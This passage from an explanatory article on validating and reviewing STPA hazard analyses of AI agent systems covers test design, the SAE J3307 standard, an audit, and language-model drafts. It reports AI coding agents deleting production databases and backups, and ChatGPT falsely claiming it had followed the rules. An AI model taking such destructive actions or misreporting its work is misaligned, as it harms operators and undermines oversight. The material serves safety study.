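3. Each team ranks its entries by urgency and gives a dated copy to an outside organisation, so that nobody can change it later. If the company adds a tool or credential, the teams file a dated update before the change goes live.
4. The researchers decide in advance what counts as an incident, including dangerous actions that happened to cause no loss. They collect incidents from the services' logs for a year.
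5. Scorers, again unaware of the methods, decide whether each list contains the incident.

The last step needs strict rules for what counts as a match. "Agent does something harmful with the shell" would match almost any incident, so a match should name the right controller, action and context. Even then, people will disagree. *Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods* (Potts, Anderson and colleagues, 2014) compared two lists of risks for the same clinic, one with 61 entries and one with 72. Two researchers independently judged which entries matched, and their agreement had a kappa of only 0.48, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They reached a consensus after adding a category for partial matches. A test of STPA should include that category from the start and report the score with and without partial matches.

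The scorers also need accurate incident records. Wang and colleagues checked 253 reports of agent incidents against more detailed sources and corrected 76 of them. The OECD's AI-written summary *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* reports "significant data loss" but does not mention that Railway recovered the data.

Early fixes, which made Google's results hard to interpret, would distort the score too. Suppose a design has 20 flaws, each of which would cause one incident during the year. STPA finds 14, and the company fixes 12 of those before launch. Eight incidents then occur, six from flaws that STPA missed and two from flaws that it found but nobody fixed. Scored against the incidents alone, STPA appears to have found

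2 / 8 = 25%

of the flaws, when it really found 14 / 20 = 70%. A team that found the same 14 flaws and fixed none would score 70%, so the test would reward companies for ignoring the analysis.

The researchers can reproduce each serious flaw in a simulation of the original design, since it would be wrong to leave the flaw in place to get a better measurement. They can use the method of Wang and colleagues, who built two versions of each incident, one with the suspected cause and a matched one without it, and ran agents in both. In one incident, from July 2025, a Replit coding agent deleted another company's production database. In the version with the suspected cause, the project's tests used the production database, and agents wiped it in about half of the sessions. In the matched version, the tests used a temporary database, and agents left the production database intact in all 15 sessions.

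Across all the rebuilt incidents, the five models caused the reported harm in 18% to 33% of sessions with the suspected cause and in at most 1% without it. The researchers reproduced 89% of the failures they attempted, but only after trying older models and changing some of the simulations, so a flaw that causes no harm in simulation may still be real. Companies in a prospective test would have an advantage over researchers working from news reports, because they could save the agent's instructions, conversation and tool outputs from the first day.

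If a system like the shop's has one incident every two years, the test would need about 200 deployments to collect 100 incidents in one year. The researchers should also report how many of the matching entries each team had ranked as urgent, because an entry about the PocketOS token would have been of little use at number 180 if the company had stopped reading the list at number 20.

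## Checking the quality of an analysis, including one written with a language model

Suppose the shop's owner hires a consultant to analyse the four agents and receives a 60-page document with 250 loss scenarios. The owner has to accept it, send it back or reject it before the agents go live. There are no incidents yet to compare it with, and there is no published estimate of how many dangers a typical analysis overlooks. The owner can still check whether the consultant did the work STPA calls for, who or what wrote each part, and whether the findings are consistent with each other.

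### What the SAE standard requires

For years a reviewer could compare an analysis with the handbook, but there was no agreed minimum it had to meet. SAE International, an engineering body that writes standards for cars and aircraft, published one in March 2025. Its 42-page *System Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) Standard for All Industries*, which engineers call J3307, defines the terms, the steps, the order of activities and the expected results.

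The J3307 standard divides each of STPA's four steps into smaller ones. For each smaller step, it gives the objectives, the activities and a list of required deliverables, all of which the team must document (Vernacchia, 2025, *The First Cross-Industry STPA Standard*). A consultant who claims compliance therefore can't hand over only a list of unsafe actions. The owner can also ask for the losses, hazards, control structure and scenarios, and can write J3307 into the contract. The standard covers management support, the people who take part, and an implementation plan for the project, and has a section on facilitators, experienced practitioners who guide a team through the method. A companion document, J3187, explains how to do the work.

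SAE International adds that a team can use the standard to demonstrate that it has carried out an "effective" STPA. If "effective" means that the analysis found the dangers that matter, this claim is too strong, because a team could document every deliverable and still overlook the payments key on the shop's web server. A compliance check is better for identifying an incomplete analysis than for confirming a good one, because a missing deliverable shows that some of the work is missing.

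*Learnings from Creation of SAE J3307* (Vernacchia, 2025) reports that 95% of the task force that wrote the requirements were STPA practitioners. They used SAE's existing FMEA standard as a template, which helped when a committee member argued that STPA should have only a "recommended practice" rather than a full standard. Practitioners know which shortcuts ruin an analysis, but a group with so few outsiders had little reason to ask whether all the required work finds more dangers than a less demanding method would.

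### An audit against the standard

*Quality Control for Real-World STPA* (Thomas and Young, 2026) describes an audit of a government-funded, multi-year project to apply STPA to an important information system. The engineers were talented and experienced, but the project was not producing what its sponsor expected, and officials had to decide whether to continue, change course or pause. The auditors read the project's documents, interviewed the team and the people around it, and scored 70 items from the J3307 standard.

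| Score | Meaning | Number of items |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Not addressed | 57 |
| 1 | Partially addressed | 10 |
| 2 | Mostly addressed | 1 |
| 3 | Fully addressed | 0 |
| None | Not applicable | 2 |

The 68 applicable items could have earned 68 × 3 = 204 points. The project earned 10 + 2 = 12, or about 6%.

The team had used STPA's vocabulary without carrying out most of its activities. For the shop's owner, this is a useful warning that headings such as "Unsafe control actions" are very little evidence that someone has done the analysis. Thomas and Young give three main explanations. The project had no experienced facilitator to control its scope, pace and quality. The team members had no formal training in STPA. The project also had no implementation plan for who would take part, when reviews would happen and how anyone would check the results.

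The auditors acknowledge that the project began before the standard existed, so nobody could have asked the team for these deliverables in this form. Some of the zeros may reflect missing paperwork for work the team did. It is harder to explain 57 zeros that way, particularly because the auditors also found much of the completed work incorrect.

### Whether to blame the method or the team

Officials could use the audit to answer anyone who might conclude from the poor results that "STPA doesn't work". But if the method is credited with every success and the team is blamed for every failure, no result could ever count against the method. The auditors also had a stake in the answer. Thomas helped develop STPA and facilitates projects that use it, Young created a version of it for security, and their advice includes training and working with a facilitator.

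A team that leaves out most of a method has not tested it, so the method may still work. Medical researchers face the same problem when patients don't take a prescribed drug. They compare everyone who was supposed to take the drug with everyone who was not, which shows what prescribing it achieves in practice. They then look separately at the patients who took it as directed.

The same approach would work for hazard analysis. In a test with planted flaws, auditors could score how well each of 20 teams followed the standard before anyone knew how many flaws the team had found. If the ten teams with the best scores found 70% of the flaws and the other ten found 40%, good execution would seem to matter, although the better teams might just have had better engineers. A company new to STPA should then expect to find about 55%, the average, because it can't assume its team will be among the careful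 ones. If both groups found 50%, following the standard more closely would not have helped, and STPA's supporters could no longer blame poor results on execution.

The audit could not distinguish between these possibilities because it covered only one project, which the auditors knew from the start was in trouble. Thomas and Young contrast the project with a US Air Force team that took training, worked with a facilitator and needed only one or two weeks to apply STPA before a flight test of an aircraft flown by AI. They do not give that team's score on the same 70 items, and if successful projects also score close to zero, the score does not explain the failure.

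If capable engineers can work for years and still get STPA wrong, any comparison with FMEA should include the cost of a facilitator. The newcomers who found real flaws during the nuclear regulator's workshops also had an expert on hand.

### Google's trouble spreading the practice

Google has had difficulty getting engineers to do the analysis, despite plenty of expertise and enthusiasm. Holthaus writes that the company began training in 2021 with a class of 40. Engineers liked the stories about spacecraft and other machines but could not see how they applied to software, so Google rebuilt its courses around its own systems.

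Registration for the first three-day workshop filled up within a few days, but only about half of those who registered came. Holthaus attributes this to the difficulty of setting aside three days. Google responded with tutorials of 30 and 60 minutes, hoping that the most motivated people would then sign up for the longer course. People who attended the workshops enjoyed them and stayed interested, but most did not try STPA on their own systems. Google next tried a series of short recordings with homework, so that an engineer who finishes the course already has part of an analysis. Holthaus gives no results for the tutorials or the recordings.

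A certificate from a workshop is therefore weak evidence that someone can carry out an STPA. The shop's owner would learn more by asking to see one of the consultant's earlier analyses and what the client changed because of it. The owner also needs to know who at the shop will update the new analysis when the agents or their credentials change.

### Drafts written by language models

The amount of work makes it tempting to delegate the analysis to a language model. Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues (2025) point out in *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* that a small system with 20 control actions can produce 80 unsafe control actions and 320 loss scenarios. A consultant who delivers 250 scenarios may well have used a language model, as Carlucci and colleagues did.

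Early results were poor. Thomas (2024), in *Using ChatGPT to do STPA*, gave ChatGPT the STPA handbook and asked for the losses and hazards of a telecommunications satellite. It listed component failures, such as a "thermal control system malfunction", instead of hazards. When an expert objected, it responded with minimal wording changes and a statement that it had followed the rules. After two hours and 22 rounds of correction, it had produced two acceptable hazards, while human practitioners had identified three for similar satellites. A person new to STPA would typically need 20 to 30 minutes to learn this part and 10 to 20 minutes to do it. Thomas deliberately used simple prompts to match what other people were proposing.

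Other tests of that generation of models had similar results. *The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026) cites one in which experts had to correct about half of the unsafe control actions that ChatGPT-4 wrote. In *Large language models powered system safety assessment*, Kaya, Bovell and Sujan (2025) had ChatGPT and Gemini carry out STPA and FRAM without human help. Neither model considered the system as a whole or built on its own earlier answers, which is a serious weakness in a method where each step depends on the one before.

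Raeisdanaei and colleagues got better results by giving the model more to work with. They supplied GPT-4o with the handbook's control diagram for an aircraft's brakes, along with losses, hazards and sample answers, and asked for 50 unsafe control actions and 50 loss scenarios. People familiar with STPA then judged each one:

| Entry | Correct and useful | Correct but useless | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
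| Unsafe control actions | 39 | 6 | 5 |
| Loss scenarios | 49 | 1 | 0 |

The score for scenarios is too high. The list of hazards included some from the handbook's other examples, such as a satellite that can't collect data, and 22 of the 50 scenarios were about those. The judges marked all 22 as correct and useful, even though a satellite's communication error is irrelevant to an analysis of aircraft brakes. If those 22 are not counted as useful, the score is 27 out of 50, or 54%. Some of the remaining scenarios also lacked detail. One describes only a structural failure of the wing that results in a loss of airframe integrity, with no controller, action or feedback.

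The test also could not show what the model had left out, because the judges saw only the model's entries. The handbook is public, so the examples may have been in GPT-4o's training data.

Chen and Fleming (2026), in *Toward Faithful and Complete Answer Construction from a Single Document*, measured omissions, but only for an early part of the work. They had four models list the control components, such as sensors and actuators, in 100 patents and compared the lists with reference answers.

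| Procedure | Share of the real components found | Share of the listed items that were right |
|---|---|---|
| Ask once | 65.6% | 57.3% |
| Ask four times and merge the lists | 92.1% | 16.9% |
| Add four checks of each item | 81.4% | 73.8% |

The paper's discussion puts the 92% and the 74% side by side, but no single procedure achieved both. Many of the wrong items were second names for a component already on the list. With checking, the models still missed almost one component in five, and such gaps multiply later. If an entry needs a sensor, a controller and an actuator, and the model finds each with an independent probability of 0.81, it has all three for only

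0.81³ ≈ 0.53

of the entries. Ordinary software then combined the components with the types of unsafe action, which raised the average from 4 entries per patent to 111. Chen and Fleming did not check whether those entries were correct, so the increase shows that the list is longer and nothing more.

Similarity to an expert's document is another misleading measure. In *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?*, four models wrote worksheets from the same diagram of a plant's pipes and instruments, and all four scored above 86% for similarity to an expert's worksheet. Siddique reports that only 19% to 37% of the scenarios in that study were valid.

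### Applying STPA to the analysis tool

A tool that drafts hazard analyses can cause harm by getting them wrong, so it is reasonable to analyze the tool's own hazards. Thomas sketched such an analysis in 2024, with the human expert as the controller and ChatGPT as the controlled process. One unsafe control action was the expert accepting incomplete results. Possible causes included having too much text to read, which pushes the expert to rely on rules of thumb, and having years of practice at spotting human mistakes, which differ from a language model's. Zafar, Carella and Mata (2025) also used STPA to study language models in safety-critical work, and recommended validation and training for engineers.

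The most detailed attempt is *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, from July 2026. Its tool uses ordinary software, rather than the model, to create a slot for every combination of controller, control action and type of unsafe action. The model has to fill each slot or explain why it does not apply, so it can't skip a question such as what happens if an action comes too late. The model can still leave a controller out of the diagram, and the tool then creates no slots for that controller. A reviewer should also read the entries marked "not applicable", because the tool gave that label to eight slots where one model's answers broke off partway.

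The researchers had five models analyze three systems: a car's emergency brakes, an infusion pump and a drone's automatic landing. Given the same instructions, GPT-4o listed an average of 45 unsafe control actions per system and Claude Sonnet 4 listed an average of 183. Nobody had a list of the real dangers to check these against, so the longer lists could be thorough or padded.

The paper's other results depend on references that the researchers wrote themselves. They used STPA on their tool to derive eight rules for running it, such as logging every call to the model. They then used keywords to check whether a model's own analysis of the tool covered these rules. Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4 together covered all eight, while two versions of GPT-4o covered three. In a separate test, the researchers used 20 requests designed to provoke bad behaviour, such as inventing a safety standard.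 Adding 21 specific instructions for STPA raised the average score from 1.03 to 1.85 out of 2, while a general instruction to be helpful, harmless and honest made almost no difference.

A first trial suggested that the tool covered all eight rules only when it had the fullest instructions. This did not hold when the researchers repeated the trial with fixed settings. The tool then covered three rules with the fullest instructions and six with no instructions. The researchers disclose this, and also that they did not compare the tool with human experts.

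Newer models will probably make fewer of the errors reported in these studies, and the gap between Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-4o is consistent with that. But better models also write more convincingly. None of the studies measured how many real dangers a finished STPA missed.

### Checking links and deciding on losses

Language models have done well at checking which entries in an analysis should be linked. Raeisdanaei and colleagues asked GPT-4o about 75 pairs of hazards and losses from five of the handbook's examples. It found all of the handbook's links among these pairs and proposed nine more. At least one of the nine was clearly right, because it linked the hazard of exposing a bystander to radiation with the loss of injury to a patient or bystander.

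The shop's owner could have a language model go through all 250 scenarios and flag those without a constraint. This is a good job for a model because a person can check each answer by reading two sentences, and a wrong suggestion wastes only a few seconds. Hong and colleagues similarly found language models effective at working through the checklist of unsafe actions, with practitioners reviewing the output.

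Deciding what counts as a loss is different, because it depends on what the people with a stake in the shop will accept. A model might help find omissions from the shop's list of losses, such as the loss of customers' privacy, which came up in the example analysis only at the operations agent's shell. But the owner has to decide whether a leaked address is unacceptable and how much delay in refunds to accept to avoid a wrong one. If the consultant can't say who approved the list of losses, the owner should go back to the first step, even if the later steps look good.

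### Why the order of work matters

A reviewer who reads a fluent draft may stop looking for what it lacks. Siddique gives this effect a mathematical form, with illustrative numbers. Suppose an engineer working alone would find 85% of the dangers and a language model would find 65%. If the engineer starts from the model's draft, four things reduce the chance of finding a danger that the draft missed. The draft frames the search (0.8), checking it uses up most of the time (0.3), the engineer doubts findings that the draft does not share (0.7), and managers shorten the schedule (0.6). The chance falls to

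0.8 × 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.85 ≈ 0.086,

so together they find

0.65 + 0.35 × 0.086 ≈ 0.68.

That is 68%, which is worse than the engineer alone. If the engineer finishes an analysis first and then asks the model to find gaps, a similar calculation gives 90%.

People tend to rely too much on automated advice, but nobody has measured these four effects in safety work. A better draft would also change the result. By Siddique's formula, starting from the draft does no harm once the model finds about 84% of the hazards (the paper gives 74%, which does not follow from its own numbers). Some current models may already reach that level on some systems.

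Before opening the consultant's document, the shop's owner and the person on call could spend an hour writing down ten ways that a refund, an order or a server change could go wrong. If three of the ten are missing from the document, the consultant should explain why. The owner should also ask which parts a model wrote, and whether anyone had analysed the system before reading those parts. Siddique notes that a finished table based on careful human reasoning can look identical to a model's draft that somebody tidied up.

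### A short checklist for the reviewer

Five faults are easy to spot without repeating the analysis. Hazards that name components and a diagram with no people are both reasons to send the whole document back, because every later step builds on the hazards and the diagram. The consultant can usually fix the other three faults in the existing document. A design may have no missing feedback, but this is rare, so an analysis that finds none needs an explanation.

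Checking a random sample of scenarios is enough to start with when reviewing the links between scenarios and constraints. If 25 of the 250 scenarios aren't linked to any constraint, a random sample of 20 has a nearly 90% chance of including at least one of them. An analysis can pass all five checks and still miss a danger, so the checks are more useful for rejecting an analysis than for deciding to trust it.

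| Fault | Sign in the document | What a sound analysis has |
|---|---|---|
| Hazards name components | "The inventory service fails" | A state of the whole shop: "The shop owes suppliers for more goods than it can expect to sell" |
| Unsafe actions lack context | "Support agent issues a wrong refund" | The true circumstances: "...when the shop has the goods to fill the order" |
| No missing feedback found | Every controller seems to know all it needs, and no entry mentions the age of a figure | For each decision, the information it needs, where that comes from and how old it may be |
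| No person in the diagram | The coordinator agent is the top box, or alerts go to nobody | The owner, the person on call and the warehouse staff, with what each can see and do |
| No link from scenario to constraint | A scenario ends with "monitor closely" or with nothing | A constraint, something that enforces it and a test, or an open risk that the owner has accepted by name |
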